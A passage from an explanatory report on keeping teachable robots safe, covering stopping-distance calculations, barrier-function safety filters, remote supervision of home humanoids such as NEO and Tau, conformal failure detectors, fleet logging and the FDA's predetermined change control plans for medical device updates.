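|---|---|---|
| Person walks until the arm has stopped | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) | 0.64 m |
| Arm continues before braking | 0.5 × 0.1 | 0.05 m |
| Arm brakes to a stop | ½ × 0.5 × 0.3 | 0.075 m |
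| Total before allowances | | about 0.77 m |

The figure of 1.6 m/s comes from another standard, ISO 13855. According to *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026), it assumes 1.6 m/s for a walking body and 2.0 m/s for a reaching hand or arm. At 2.0 m/s, the total above rises to about 0.93 m. For a light curtain, a row of light beams across an opening, C is 8(b − 14) millimetres, where b is the thickness in millimetres of the thinnest object the curtain reliably detects. A curtain with b = 30 adds 128 mm, because fingers can get some way through before they interrupt a beam. Error in the robot's own position adds almost nothing, typically 0.1 mm according to *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance*.

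More than four-fifths of the 0.77 m is the distance the person walks before the arm stops, so the arm's stopping time matters far more than the distance the arm travels. If a heavier part doubles the braking time to 0.6 s, the total grows to 1.32 m. If the worker instead halves the arm's speed and it brakes equally hard, its braking time halves and the total falls to about 0.44 m.

*Safety considerations for autonomous, modular robotics in aerospace manufacturing* includes the tool and any part attached to it in the space that a stopping robot may occupy. If the worker teaches the arm to carry a rod that sticks out 40 cm and the safety system still measures from the gripper, the rod takes up more than half of the 0.77 m.

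Many installations use fixed zones. In *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026), a laser scanner monitors a protective field around the arm and a larger warning field around that. The arm runs at full speed while both are empty. As a person crosses the warning field, the arm's speed falls in proportion to the person's remaining distance from the protective field, reaching zero at its edge.

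### A filter that corrects each movement

Slowing or stopping the arm is a crude response when it could simply move round the person. A safety filter can change the direction of a movement as well as its speed. Engineers often build one around a barrier function, a number h that the software calculates from the present situation. The situation counts as safe as long as h is zero or more. For a minimum gap of 0.3 m between arm and person, with d as the present gap in metres:

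h = d − 0.3

A filter that waited until h reached zero would be too late, since the arm needs time to slow down. The filter therefore limits how fast h may fall:

dh/dt ≥ −γh

The rate constant γ sets how cautious the filter is. With γ at 1 per second and a person who stands still, the arm may approach at no more than d − 0.3 metres per second. This allows 0.5 m/s at a gap of 0.8 m, 0.1 m/s at 0.4 m, and no approach at 0.3 m. An arm that starts at 0.8 m and always approaches at the maximum allowed speed is 0.48 m away after one second and 0.32 m away after three, and it keeps getting closer to the 0.3 m limit without crossing it.

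The filter changes the proposed movement as little as it can. If the taught program proposes a velocity u₀, and n is the direction from the arm to the person, the software looks for the velocity u that minimises

‖u − u₀‖² subject to n·u ≤ γh

Suppose the gap is 0.4 m and the program's proposed velocity is 0.5 m/s towards the person and 0.3 m/s sideways. The filter cuts the speed towards the person to 0.1 m/s and leaves the sideways speed unchanged, so the arm slides past.

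This calculation fails if the person walks in. At 1.6 m/s, the person's own movement closes the gap, and the condition on the arm's approach speed v becomes:

v + 1.6 ≤ d − 0.3

At a gap of 0.8 m, v can be at most −1.1 m/s, so the arm must retreat at 1.1 m/s or faster. If it is approaching at 0.5 m/s and can change its velocity by 2.5 m/s every second, it would take 0.64 s to reach that retreat speed, and the person walks more than a metre in that time. A wall or another worker may also be behind the arm. Even a motionless arm meets the condition only while the person is at least 1.9 m away.

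The guarantee that h stays at or above zero holds only if the arm can always make some movement that satisfies the condition, which it can't here. The barrier is also badly chosen, because it treats a person walking up to a motionless arm as a violation, whereas separation monitoring requires only that the arm has stopped by the time the person reaches it.

### Three controllers compared on an industrial arm

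A better barrier accounts for braking from the start. *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (Parma, Tonola and colleagues, 2026) used h = d_min − C, where d_min is the smallest gap that would occur between the arm and the person if the arm immediately began a full stop, and C is a margin of 0.25 m. The prediction uses the person's current acceleration, so the arm doesn't have to assume that someone slowing down at the bench will keep walking.

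Parma and colleagues compared three controllers on a UR10e, an industrial arm that they hung from the ceiling. The first was a standard separation module that keeps to the route and only adjusts speed. It lets the arm approach at no more than

v = √(w² + (aT)² + 2a(d − C)) − aT − w

where w is the person's walking speed, a the arm's braking rate and T the reaction time. With the settings in the experiment (1.6 m/s, 2.5 m/s² and 0.15 s), this works out at 0.56 m/s for a gap of 1 m and zero at 0.49 m.

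The second controller was a filter that could bend the route freely. The third also used the barrier, but it could slow the arm along its route and had to keep the joints within a set distance of that route, a region Parma and colleagues call a tube. All three repeated the same pick-and-place task in simulation for 15,000 seconds, just over four hours, with the same recording of a person's movements.

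| Controller | Laps completed | Average time per lap | Points on the route reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard module | 41 | 366 s | 100% |
| Filter with free movement | 994 | 15 s | 62.91% |
| Filter with a tube | 789 | 19 s | 92.91% |

The filter that let the arm move freely completed the most laps, but the arm missed more than a third of its target points and swung into the operator's workspace. The tube is especially useful for a hand-taught route, because a worker may have led the arm around a clamp that the safety software has no record of. If a filter then moves the arm off the route to avoid a person, the arm could hit the clamp. On the real arm, the tube brought the average deviation from the route down from 2.3 cm to 1.1 cm.

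The comparison probably understates how well the standard module would work in a factory, because a recorded person, unlike a colleague, cannot wait for the arm to finish or step back when it slows down.

The evidence on safety is weaker than the evidence on productivity. Parma and colleagues don't report how many collisions each controller had or prevented. In a test with the real arm and live tracking, the third controller's barrier fell below zero when the person approached quickly, and for short periods the arm kept moving towards the person because it could not reverse at once. Their conclusion that the framework mathematically guarantees safety is therefore too strong. They suggest a larger margin C to deal with this problem, though it would make the arm slow down earlier and more often.

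The filter also ran in Python on a desktop computer. It failed to find a solution in time in 0.0004% of its 2-millisecond cycles, or about once every eight minutes, and repeated its previous command each time. One repeated command will rarely matter, but this falls far short of the evidence required for performance level d. A factory could sensibly use such a filter to avoid unnecessary stops, with a certified protective stop as a backup for the cases the filter gets wrong.

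A filter needs only the proposed movement, so it could correct a vision-language-action model in the same way, but the results with a fixed route might not carry over. Garg and colleagues' robot worked without new images for at least half a second at a time, and a filter that runs 500 times a second could alter about 250 commands in that time. The network might then have to continue from a position that its demonstrations did not cover. The filter could reduce collisions but also cause the robot to finish fewer tasks, so a fair test has to measure both, with and without the filter. Kumar and colleagues' filter did well on both measures, but with much simpler learned motions.

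### Handing over to a simpler controller

An older scheme, the Simplex architecture, lets the taught program or neural network run the arm uncorrected while a monitor keeps calculating whether a second, much simpler controller could still bring the arm to safety. The monitor switches control to the simple controller before that becomes impossible. For an industrial arm, the simple controller may only have to brake the arm and hold it still.

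In the walking example, the arm needs 0.77 m to stop in time. If the monitor checks the gap ten times a second, the gap can shrink by another 0.21 m between checks. The monitor must therefore hand over at about 0.98 m, unless the 0.1 s reaction time already includes the delay between checks.

The main advantage for taught tasks is that engineers don't have to analyse the taught program, only verify the monitor and a single-purpose controller. The disadvantage is that work stops completely in situations where a filter would have slowed the arm or moved it aside. If the monitor returns control to the program as soon as the person steps back, the program may drive the arm straight at them again, so designers usually require a larger gap for restarting than for stopping. The two methods can also be combined. When no movement satisfies all the conditions of Parma and colleagues' third controller,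 the controller brakes as hard as the motors allow.

An arm bolted to a ceiling is usually safe when it stays still, but not if its gripper has just clamped somebody's hand to the table. For a walking humanoid, even the stopping time is uncertain. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* notes that it depends on how the robot balances and where it is in its stride. The study therefore bases its safety distance on the longest stop measured and does not claim that the distance is certified.

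### Blades, hot loads and blocked cameras

Every limit so far concerns where the arm is, how fast it moves or how hard it pushes. A taught task can add a hazard that these limits don't cover. Such hazards are separate from the hazards of meaning that arise with spoken instructions. If the worker teaches the arm to trim plastic with a blade, a light touch at low speed can cut someone. A casting at 200 °C burns skin however lightly it presses. The introduction to Part 2 similarly compares a small hot metal bolt with a large box of paper tissues, and the scope of Part 2 excludes loads such as molten metal and acids.

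Moving the arm to another bench can be just as important, even if the program stays the same. An arm that used to push people aside can crush them if the new bench is beside a wall. If the bench is beside a walkway, people who have never seen the arm work will pass close to it.

Another weakness of separation monitoring is that it depends on detecting people. Parma and colleagues used a camera that locates 18 points on the body, and a radar to check the person's position. In *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework*, neural networks locate people in the workspace, and the robot speeds up when every part of their bodies is far enough away. If the network fails to detect an arm reaching in from behind a crate, the robot may move at full speed next to it.

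If a stack of boxes hides the person in the earlier example until the gap is only 0.5 m, the safety system still reacts as quickly and the arm still brakes as hard, but the arm and the person meet after about a quarter of a second, while the arm is moving at 0.26 m/s. A taught task can itself create such a blind spot, for instance if the worker teaches the arm to lift a large panel that blocks the camera's view. Testing the camera with small brackets would not have revealed this.

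Force limiting doesn't need to detect anyone in advance, which is one reason factories often combine the two methods. According to OSHA, the arm then runs fast while nobody is near and, when somebody approaches, slows to a speed at which contact is acceptable. Force limiting can't make the blade safe, because no contact with it is acceptable. An arm carrying the blade therefore needs a physical guard, or sensors reliable enough to be the only protection.

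### Who assesses a new task

Under the 2025 edition, a robot application includes the workpieces and the task program as well as the machine. The edition avoids the term "collaborative robot", and according to ÚNMS SR's text, only an application can be developed and validated as collaborative. On a strict reading, a worker who saves a new movement has therefore changed the validated application.

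OSHA's manual gives similar guidance, although it is based on the 2012 US standard. The employer should keep the risk assessment and review it after any change to the application. Similar applications in the same plant should each have their own assessment, even with identical equipment, because the parts, movements and surroundings may differ.

A review does not always mean starting again. Moving the tray ten centimetres should take someone a few minutes to check, while a blade calls for a full assessment. A reasonable division might look like this:

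| What the worker teaches | What someone should do before the arm runs by itself |
|---|---|
| New positions for the same part, well inside the assessed area | Check the new route for places where the arm could clamp a hand or reach a face |
| A longer or heavier part | Measure the stopping time again and recalculate the force and separation limits |
| A blade, or a hot or corrosive load | Carry out a new risk assessment, probably with physical guards |
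| The same task at another bench | Carry out a new risk assessment of the bench and its surroundings |

According to OSHA, the integrator, the company that installs the robot for a particular job, must complete the first assessment and give the employer the results before the robot goes into service. An employer that installs the robot itself takes on the integrator's duties. OSHA's manual recommends including the affected workers in the assessment. A worker who has just taught the robot a task knows that task best but can hardly be expected to recalculate a separation distance, so that worker should not be the only person to approve the task.

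Employers may not realise that this duty has passed to them. Viager describes the problem from an automation adviser's point of view in *Companies are Unaware of Unsafe Robots in Action*. In his example, a customer attaches a gripper with sharp metal edges, which makes a new assessment necessary. He adds that such a customer can count as the manufacturer in the EU. His article is an opinion piece and doesn't show how common the mistake is, but easier teaching would probably make it more common.

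An integrator could avoid most repeat assessments by assessing a range of tasks in advance. The range might cover smooth parts of up to 2 kg, held in the present gripper, at this bench and below shoulder height. The worker could then teach any task within that range. The safety system can enforce the limits on height, speed and force. To check that nobody has changed these settings, the employer can compare their checksum, a short code calculated from all of them, with the one recorded at the last inspection. Neither the safety system nor the checksum would detect a knife in the gripper, so the employer still needs a rule about tools and a supervisor who enforces it.

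ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* (2025) doesn't apply in a household because it excludes consumer products and any place that the public or non-working adults can access.

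## Home humanoids watched after delivery

A household has no integrator or supervisor to check a newly taught task. Companies that put humanoid robots into homes have so far relied on people who watch or steer the robots through their cameras. In late 2026 the two clearest examples are NEO, a robot that the US company 1X is selling to households, and a cleaning service that Tau Robotics runs in San Francisco.

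### NEO: basic chores, and an expert for the rest

In 1X's launch statement, *NEO Home Robot*, Jang, Sleeper and Børnich (2025) promised the first home deliveries in 2026. In April, 1X (2026) announced that its California factory had begun full production and that the robots were going to its laboratory and to internal home testing. Employees had priority for the first robots, according to SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*. Dagens PS's *Robotmiljonären köper lyxstuga för 89 miljoner*, a late 2026 article about the founder's new holiday home, found no confirmation that customer deliveries had begun. There is therefore no public record yet of how NEO behaves among ordinary buyers.

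According to Jang and colleagues, NEO will open doors for guests, fetch items and turn off the lights from the first day. SMARTmania reports that 1X has blocked cooking at the start, a limit that owners can't change by teaching the robot. For a chore that NEO doesn't know, the owner books a session with a "1X Expert", an employee in the United States who steers the robot with a virtual-reality headset. The owner has to approve the connection by voice or phone, and lights around the robot's ears change colour while the expert is connected. In one early press trial, in which a person steered every movement, NEO took more than a minute to bring a bottle of water from the fridge and nearly fell while closing a dishwasher.

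1X later made a bolder claim, writing in January 2026 that owners could ask NEO anything and watch it attempt the task entirely autonomously. The software generates a short video of how the task should look and converts it into movements. SMARTmania reports that it had trouble with pouring and needed 12 seconds of computing for five seconds of movement. The robot therefore starts moving based on a view of the room that is at least 12 seconds old. 1X's founder was more cautious than its website, admitting, according to The Jerusalem Post, that remote operators would do most of the work at first.

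Owners can teach NEO only in a limited sense. They can set a schedule, mark rooms it must not enter, and tell it things it remembers in later conversations. They can also steer it with their own headset, but SMARTmania describes this as a way to control the robot and attributes its learning to the experts' sessions.

Those sessions improve the model that all NEOs share, and Jang and colleagues expect new abilities to arrive with software updates. 1X can test one new model before releasing it, which is far more practical than testing the 50,000 separate household policies considered earlier. However, a robot may behave differently after an update even if its owner has taught it nothing.

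### Tau: a cleaner with a driver

Tau keeps its robots and brings them to the customer for an hour at a time. The service began in late July 2026. According to KTVU's *Robot house cleaning service is being offered in this Bay Area city*, Tau had eight robots, most of them still used for development. Maxam (2026) reports in *San Francisco residents can now book humanoid robots for regular home cleaning* that in December the service was still open only to selected applicants, and a person still operated each robot from a central location with help from AI.

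Nobody outside Tau Robotics can say how much its robots do alone. Tau's chief executive told KTVU that an operator and AI control each robot jointly. Newsit's *Ρομπότ στο Σαν Φρανσίσκο κάνει σκούπισμα, σφουγγάρισμα και το σπίτι «λαμπίκο»*, which relays a Reuters report, says the robot can wipe, vacuum and mop on its own and needs an operator to load a dishwasher, make a bed or scrub a bath. But CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen* quotes the chief executive as saying that mostly humans direct where it vacuums. The two reports also disagree on whether it can manage stairs. Humanoid.guide's *Tau Robotics offers humanoid home cleaning at $30 an hour* notes that available reports don't establish how often an operator intervenes, the first figure a safety assessor would ask for.

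Some of Tau's limits don't depend on what the robot has learned. The robots don't use ladders or handle medication or cash, according to PYMNTS's *$30 an Hour Buys a Robot Housekeeper in San Francisco*. An adult must stay home for the whole visit. The Gadgeteer's *Tau’s $30 Robot Cleaner Signs Away Your Home Footage* (2026) adds that the customer can put a room, a corner or a glass cabinet out of bounds, and that anyone present can end the visit.

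### Robots that fall when they lose power

Both robots have to keep moving to stay upright, so one that loses power may fall on whoever is beside it. NEO weighs 30 kg, and Tau's robot weighs about 35 kg, according to Newsit. Ken Goldberg, a robotics professor at Berkeley, told CBS News that a fallen humanoid may also thrash about as it tries to get up. "You wouldn't want this thing anywhere near a child or a baby," he said. Tau's operators can put a robot into a safety mode that makes it lie down. This is gentler than a fall, but it takes time and needs clear floor space.

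Three safety standards are relevant to home humanoids. ISO 13482, from 2014, covers personal care robots, including mobile servants that fetch and carry. A revision that widens it to service robots in general was still a draft in 2025. ISO has been drafting 25785-1 for robots that balance actively, but the project was at an early stage in 2025 and its working title restricts it to industrial robots. Developers could apply its methods to home humanoids, but the standard would not cover those robots. UL 3300, a published North American standard, covers robots for service, communication, information, education and entertainment, in homes as well as businesses.

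In its launch statement, 1X calls NEO the safest humanoid on earth but names no standard and gives no test result. It bases the claim on the robot's design, which has a soft body and motors that pull on tendons. A soft body helps in a light collision. However, Jang and colleagues also say NEO can carry 25 kg, so it could still hit someone with a hard or heavy object, such as a cast-iron pot or a full laundry basket.

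### How much a remote supervisor can prevent

A person watching through the cameras can recognise many hazards that no speed limit covers, such as a bottle of bleach beside the baby food. Supervision is much weaker against sudden movement. If the picture takes 0.2 seconds to reach the operator, the operator takes 0.8 seconds to react, and the command takes 0.1 seconds to return, a toddler running at 1.5 m/s covers 1.65 metres before the robot begins to stop. Tau told CBS News that its technicians keep people and robots from getting too close. They can do this when an adult wanders over to look, but to protect a running toddler the robot needs its own sensors and stop function.

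Tau has also disabled the microphones for privacy. The operator can speak to the household through the robot but cannot hear a reply, so somebody who shouts "stop" from behind the robot gets no response from the operator. NEO's experts can hear through the robot, according to BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger*. A robot could itself recognise the word "stop" without sending any sound to the company, which would restore much of the safety with little loss of privacy.

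One operator for each robot is expensive, so the next step would be for each operator to watch several. Suppose one person supervises ten robots and each needs help for two minutes an hour. The chance that at least one of the other nine needs help at the moment a robot calls is:

1 − (29/30)⁹ ≈ 0.26

In about a quarter of cases, the supervisor is already busy, so the robot has to wait safely by itself. This is easy if it is holding a duster, but harder if it is carrying a laundry basket and is halfway down the stairs.

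Tau's chief executive said of the robot's abilities, "we are not entirely sure ourselves where the limits are." The chief executive also told CBS News that the company wants to reach 1,000 cleanings a week in San Francisco by 2027 and phase out its technicians around 2028 or 2029. Goldberg thinks robots will need another decade to clean homes effectively.

A good record under supervision would not by itself justify withdrawing the operators. If nobody were hurt in a year at 1,000 visits a week, or 52,000 visits, the rule of 3/n would put the injury rate below about one in 17,000 visits, but only for a robot with an operator. Suppose operators prevented a collision once in 500 visits, or 104 times that year. If one in ten of those collisions would have injured someone, the same robot without an operator would injure someone about once in 5,000 visits.

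Tau should therefore count interventions as carefully as injuries, and record whether the operator took over to prevent harm or only because the robot was stuck. It could also run an automatic failure detector in the background, without letting it act, and check how many of the 104 interventions it would have flagged and how early. An alarm 0.2 seconds before a collision is too late to prevent it if the robot takes 0.3 seconds to stop.

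### A failure detector with a known false-alarm rate

A failure detector is a runtime monitor that estimates whether the policy is going wrong. Several times a second, it calculates a score that rises as the robot's behaviour becomes less normal. One way to calculate the score is to have the network generate several movements from the same camera image, each starting from different random noise, and measure how much they differ. A robot that has carried many mugs should generate nearly the same movement each time. If half of the movements go left of a chair and half go right, the policy may be going wrong, or it may have learned two good routes.

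The detector needs a threshold above which it raises an alarm. An engineer could guess one, but a method called conformal prediction sets it from data. The company lets the robot do the task until it has 50 successful runs that played no part in training the policy or the detector. From each run it keeps only the highest score. It sorts these 50 numbers from smallest to largest and chooses an acceptable share of false alarms, here α = 5%. With n runs, the threshold is the k-th smallest score, where k is the following value, rounded up:

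k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ = ⌈51 × 0.95⌉ = ⌈48.45⌉ = 49

The 49th smallest of 50 scores is the second largest. If the five largest were 0.48, 0.51, 0.55, 0.62 and 0.71, the alarm would sound for any score above 0.62.

If the robot makes one more successful run, it does so under the same conditions as the first 50, so the new score is equally likely to hold any of the 51 places in the order. It exceeds the threshold only if it ranks 50th or 51st. The probability of that is 2/51, or 3.9%, which is within the target. With the 48th score as the threshold, the probability would be 3/51, or 5.9%, which is too high. This calculation doesn't depend on how the network works or on the shape of the score distribution.

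Keeping the highest score of each run is essential. If the engineer instead allowed 5% false alarms at every check, more than 99% of good runs with 100 independent checks would set off the alarm.

The guarantee limits false alarms but not missed failures. A detector that ignored the robot and drew one random number per run would also meet the 5% target for false alarms, and it would catch about 4% of failures. To find out how many failures a detector catches, the company has to test it on failures, for instance by having the robot spill cold water on purpose or by putting a crash-test doll in its way.

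The 5% is also an average over all the sets of 50 runs that the company might have collected. Any one set can be unrepresentative, so the true false-alarm rate has about a 28% chance of exceeding 5% and about a 3% chance of exceeding 10%. More calibration runs reduce this spread. A 5% target needs at least 19 runs, because with 18 the formula would select the 19th smallest score, which doesn't exist.

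False alarms add up across a fleet. If each of Tau's 1,000 weekly visits consisted of 20 short tasks, a 5% false-alarm rate would produce up to 1,000 such alarms a week, or one per visit. Operators who receive that many may start dismissing them without looking. If the company sets the target at 0.5% instead, it needs at least 199 calibration runs, and the monitor will miss more real failures because its alarm threshold is higher.

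### Why a new lesson needs new calibration

The argument about ranks holds only if the new run comes from the same conditions as the 50 old ones. Teaching the robot a different way to carry a mug changes those conditions. The new score is then no longer equally likely to take any of the 51 places, so the 5% figure is no longer justified.

After an owner teaches the robot, the detector can raise false alarms or miss a hazard. Suppose the owner corrects the robot's grip, and successful runs now typically reach a score of 0.7 because the wrist takes unfamiliar positions. With the threshold at 0.62, the alarm sounds on most good runs, and the owner will probably look for a way to turn it off. Missing a hazard is more dangerous. If every demonstration reaches across a lit burner, the network's proposals agree, so the score stays low and no alarm sounds. Recalibration wouldn't solve this, because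 the reach across the burner would count as a successful run. Only a separate limit on where the arm may go would catch it.

A company can partly check whether an old threshold still holds by counting alarms on runs that ended well. If five of the first 20 successful runs after a lesson set off the alarm, something has changed, because a 5% false alarm rate would produce that many only about once in 400 such sets. The check misses lessons that push scores down, because these reduce the number of alarms and the detector appears to be working well.

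Each new task therefore needs its own calibration. A policy that succeeded as often as Helix 2.5 did in unfamiliar homes would need about 90 runs to collect 50 successes. For the fleet of 50,000 taught policies, collecting even the minimum of 19 successes each would take at least 950,000 runs, and someone has to judge every one. If a robot like NEO does attempt whatever its owner asks, it has no calibration runs for a task on the first attempt. The cautious choice would be to allow such attempts only with a person watching and nothing hot, sharp or heavy in the robot's hands.

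Teaching isn't the only event that should prompt a new check.

| Event | What it may change | Before the robot works unwatched |
|---|---|---|
| A new or corrected task | The robot's movements and the scores of good runs | Collect new successful runs under supervision and reset the threshold |
| A new tool or object | Weight, reach, heat and sharpness | Check the limits on force and distance first, then recalibrate |
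| A new room, or rearranged furniture | The camera's view, the floor and the space for a person to step aside | Watch several runs, and recalibrate if the scores shift |
| A new person or pet | Who may be in the way, and whether they understand a warning | Review the speed and distance limits, since old scores say nothing about a baby |
| A software update | The policy behind every task | Have the company repeat its tests and issue new thresholds |

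The robot may not notice these events. It can register a new task because somebody teaches it, and a map may show that the sofa has moved, but a new resident is harder to detect. Tau tells customers that it doesn't use facial recognition or match faces between visits, so its robot has no record of who lives there. That promise is reasonable, and Tau can instead ask at each booking whether anyone new will be at home.

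### Logs, incident reports and going back a version

A detector protects one robot during one run, while logs from many homes can reveal faults too rare for any one household to recognise. If a robot drops a plate once in 10,000 runs, a family that uses it once a day would see this about once every 27 years on average. In a fleet of 10,000 robots used as often, it would happen about once a day. 1X says its factory can build that many robots in a year.

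Fleet logs also show whether an update has made things worse. If a fleet normally has ten faults a week, chance would produce 20 or more in only about one week in 300, so it is a poor explanation for a rise to 20 after an update. Sending the update to 100 robots first limits the damage from common faults but would probably not reveal the dropped plates, because 100 robots make only 700 runs in a week.

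These methods depend on robots that share a policy. If an owner has taught one robot to hold a ladder, the company has no fleet to compare it with, and the log covers only that household's experience. This is a safety argument for passing lessons through a shared model that the company can test and monitor, as 1X and Tau have chosen to do.

What a log can explain depends on the type of data it records. Boston Dynamics' *Stretch Privacy Notice* describes performance data for a warehouse robot that include hours of use, cases picked and number of faults, but no images or personal information. Such counts would show that one software version faults twice as often as another, but not that a child had been pulling on the vacuum hose.

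Tau records much more. It logs video, depth data, the robot's own measurements and every movement the operator commands. KTVU reports that it also keeps a service record of each visit for seven years, listing what the robot cleaned, how long it took and anything that went wrong. The operator's commands are particularly valuable after an accident in which a person and a network were steering the same arm. An investigator has to know which of them moved it, because the remedy might be more training for staff or a change to the model. A useful incident report would also state the software version, the task, any recent lesson, and whether the detector raised an alarm. Reports should cover near misses too, including those that happen while a person is operating the robot, such as NEO's stumble at the dishwasher.

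If the company finds from its logs that an update or a lesson is dangerous, the quickest remedy is to go back to the previous version. The company has to store the old policy together with its detector thresholds, since a threshold from the new policy does not apply to the old one. The robot should finish or safely abandon its task before it switches. The home may have changed since the old version last ran, so going back after several months requires some of the same checks as a new lesson.

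A lesson is easy to undo if it is stored as a separate file, but much harder to undo once it has entered a shared model. Tau tells customers that if they ask for their footage to be deleted, it will not use the footage again, but it cannot "un-train" a model that has already learned from it. Tau presents this limit as a privacy matter, but it applies equally to safety. If operators in one home taught the robot a harmful habit, deleting the recording would leave the habit in place. To remove the habit, the company would have to return to a model from before that visit, losing everything the robot had learned since, or train a new model without the recording.

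There is little public evidence about accidents. CBS News, KTVU and The Gadgeteer mention no injury or recall in their reports on Tau's service, but this is weak evidence of safety because so few robots are at work and each has an operator. Goldberg's warnings about falls and pinched fingers describe possible accidents, not ones he had recorded. The incidents with earlier home robots documented in these reports concern privacy.

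### What the watching costs

In 2020, development models of the Roomba J7 vacuum photographed testers' homes, and contract workers in Venezuela labelled the pictures to train AI. SMARTmania reports that some workers shared the pictures in closed social media groups, including one of a woman on the toilet. The testers had agreed to the data collection, and the companies called the sharing a breach of contract. Schneier on Security's *Deebot Robot Vacuums Are Using Photos and Audio to Train Their AI* covers a more recent case involving Ecovacs robot vacuums. It cites an Australian report and notes that the company's privacy policy allows it to keep and use recordings that owners have deleted in the app.

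A humanoid's cameras can see more of a home than a robot vacuum's, because they are higher and the humanoid opens cupboards. 1X promises to blur people in the expert's view and lets owners forbid the use of their data for improving the robot. Even if they do, the robot sometimes sends sensor data to 1X's servers to complete a task, though the company says it doesn't store the data there. Tau doesn't let customers forbid the use of their data for training. Its cameras record the whole visit, it trains its models on unblurred faces, and it keeps the footage indefinitely unless the customer asks for deletion. The Gadgeteer found that customers also grant Tau a perpetual licence to the footage, which continues after they close their account. Tau does exclude bedrooms and bathrooms unless the customer opts in.

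Many people dislike the idea of 1X using data from their homes. TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers* reports a reader poll on the subject in which 340 of 870 people chose "Sounds awful and a total breach of privacy", 409 were unsure but still liked the idea of a housekeeping robot, and 48 were happy to take part. Readers who answer such polls aren't a representative sample.

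Most of this recording is used for training, and safety would require far less. Calibrating a detector takes 50 numbers per task, which the robot can calculate and store at home. To investigate alarms, the company needs only the video around each one. If there is one alarm per visit and the company keeps the 30 seconds before and after it, it keeps one minute of an hour's recording. Matic Robots, which makes a floor-cleaning robot, processes all video on the device and collects it only when the owner authorises collection for support.

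Short clips leave out every failure that the detector missed. A button that lets anyone in the room save the last minute would recover some of these, and a live operator would notice others without a permanent recording. The company could also pay a small number of volunteers to accept full recording. This would be fairer than requiring full recording in exchange for cheap cleaning, provided the volunteers' guests and children also have a say.

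Letting households opt out of recording also weakens the evidence for safety. Parents of a baby may be especially likely to refuse, which would leave the company with the least data from homes with babies. A low fault rate across the homes that shared their data would then be weak evidence of a low rate in those parents' homes.

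## The US plan for approving medical device changes in advance

Logs and failure detectors reveal a bad change only once the robot is at work. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, can review some changes before they are made. When a maker first applies to sell a device, it can include a predetermined change control plan, which describes changes it expects to make later and the tests each one must pass. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the maker can make those changes without applying again.

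In December 2022, Congress allowed FDA to approve plans for medical device changes in advance. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs*, FDA may authorise a plan only if the device is safe and effective without any of the planned changes. A maker therefore can't sell an unsafe robot on the promise that later lessons will fix it. FDA may also require updated labelling as the device changes, performance requirements for each change, and a notice if the device stops working as intended under the plan.

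Makers commonly get a new device onto the US market by showing that it is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, called the predicate. Under the U.S. Code, a version that a maker has changed under a plan cannot serve as a predicate until FDA has cleared it in a later application. Without this rule, differences could build up from product to product, because a company could compare its new robot with one that had already changed several times, then compare its next robot with the new one.

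### What goes into a plan

FDA gives the details in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), a non-binding guidance document on devices that use AI. FDA asks for the same three parts in the current edition (2025), which has the same title.

The description of modifications lists what the maker intends to change. In the 2024 edition, FDA recommends that it contain a limited number of specific changes that the maker can verify and validate. These changes might improve accuracy, allow a new model of camera, or adapt the device to a group of patients for whom the maker previously had too little data. Every change must keep the device within its intended use.

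The modification protocol sets out how the maker will make and test each change, including how it will collect data and keep the test data separate, how it will retrain the software, what results the new version must achieve, and how the update will reach users. FDA wants the maker to compare each new version with the original device as well as with the last version. Suppose software that warns of a patient's collapse catches 90% of cases, and the test allows that figure to drop by at most two percentage points. If the maker compared each update only with the previous version, five updates could bring the figure down to 80% without failing a test, whereas comparing each one with the original as well would keep it from falling below 88%.

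If a change fails its test, the maker must record the failure and leave the change out. The maker may test again only if it traces the failure to a cause unrelated to the plan. Departing from an authorised plan generally makes the device illegal to sell, and the FDA can seize it or seek an injunction.

In the third part, the impact assessment, the maker weighs the benefits and risks of each change. The maker also has to explain how one change affects another and the combined effect of all the changes.

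The protocol in such a plan can be strict. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes a software update made under one for Fibresolve, a device that helps diagnose a lung disease. The new version had to meet the same sensitivity and specificity targets as the original, and it could not perform worse than the previous version for subgroups of patients. No patient's data could appear in both the training and test sets.

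A plan covers only changes the maker foresaw, even when an unforeseen change would help. In one of FDA's hypothetical examples, a maker retrains a hospital monitor to detect a deteriorating patient more reliably. The new version turns out to predict deterioration before it begins. The maker needs a new application before it can offer this ability, because the plan contains no method for testing predictions.

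### Automatic changes and changes for one patient

When a user teaches a robot, the robot changes without an engineer at the manufacturer deciding on each change, and every robot changes differently. The FDA's guidance allows for both possibilities. Under the guidance, a change is automatic if software implements it, and manual if a person has to act, review or decide. A change can also be global, if it is identical on every device, or local, if it depends on the clinic or the patient.

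FDA will consider plans with automatic changes but regards them as more complex. It suggests that makers set "boundaries or guardrails" for the range of automatic updates. For local changes, the plan should explain which local conditions justify a different version, and the labelling should describe each site's version. FDA also asks how the maker will check alarms and other critical safety features after an update, and whether the maker can return devices to an earlier version.

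The FDA example closest to a taught robot is software that recommends ventilator settings. The maker wants to adapt it to particular hospitals and to patients with a condition for which data used to be scarce. The maker retrains the software, checks the new recommendations against patient outcomes and adverse events, and installs the update only at those hospitals, which FDA would allow without a new application.

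In the example, the maker retrains and tests the software and can spend months on each version, but a therapist or owner teaching a robot would expect it to use a new lesson the same day. Someone would have to turn the maker's protocol into tests that the robot can run nearly unaided, and the guidance gives no worked example of this.

### How many devices have such a plan

Few makers use the option. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that Dabek and colleagues found plans for 43 (5.4%) of the 794 AI-enabled devices that FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. The public record reported a list of changes, a protocol, an impact assessment and a way of notifying users for only 72% of the plans, so buyers can't fully see what the maker may change under the rest.

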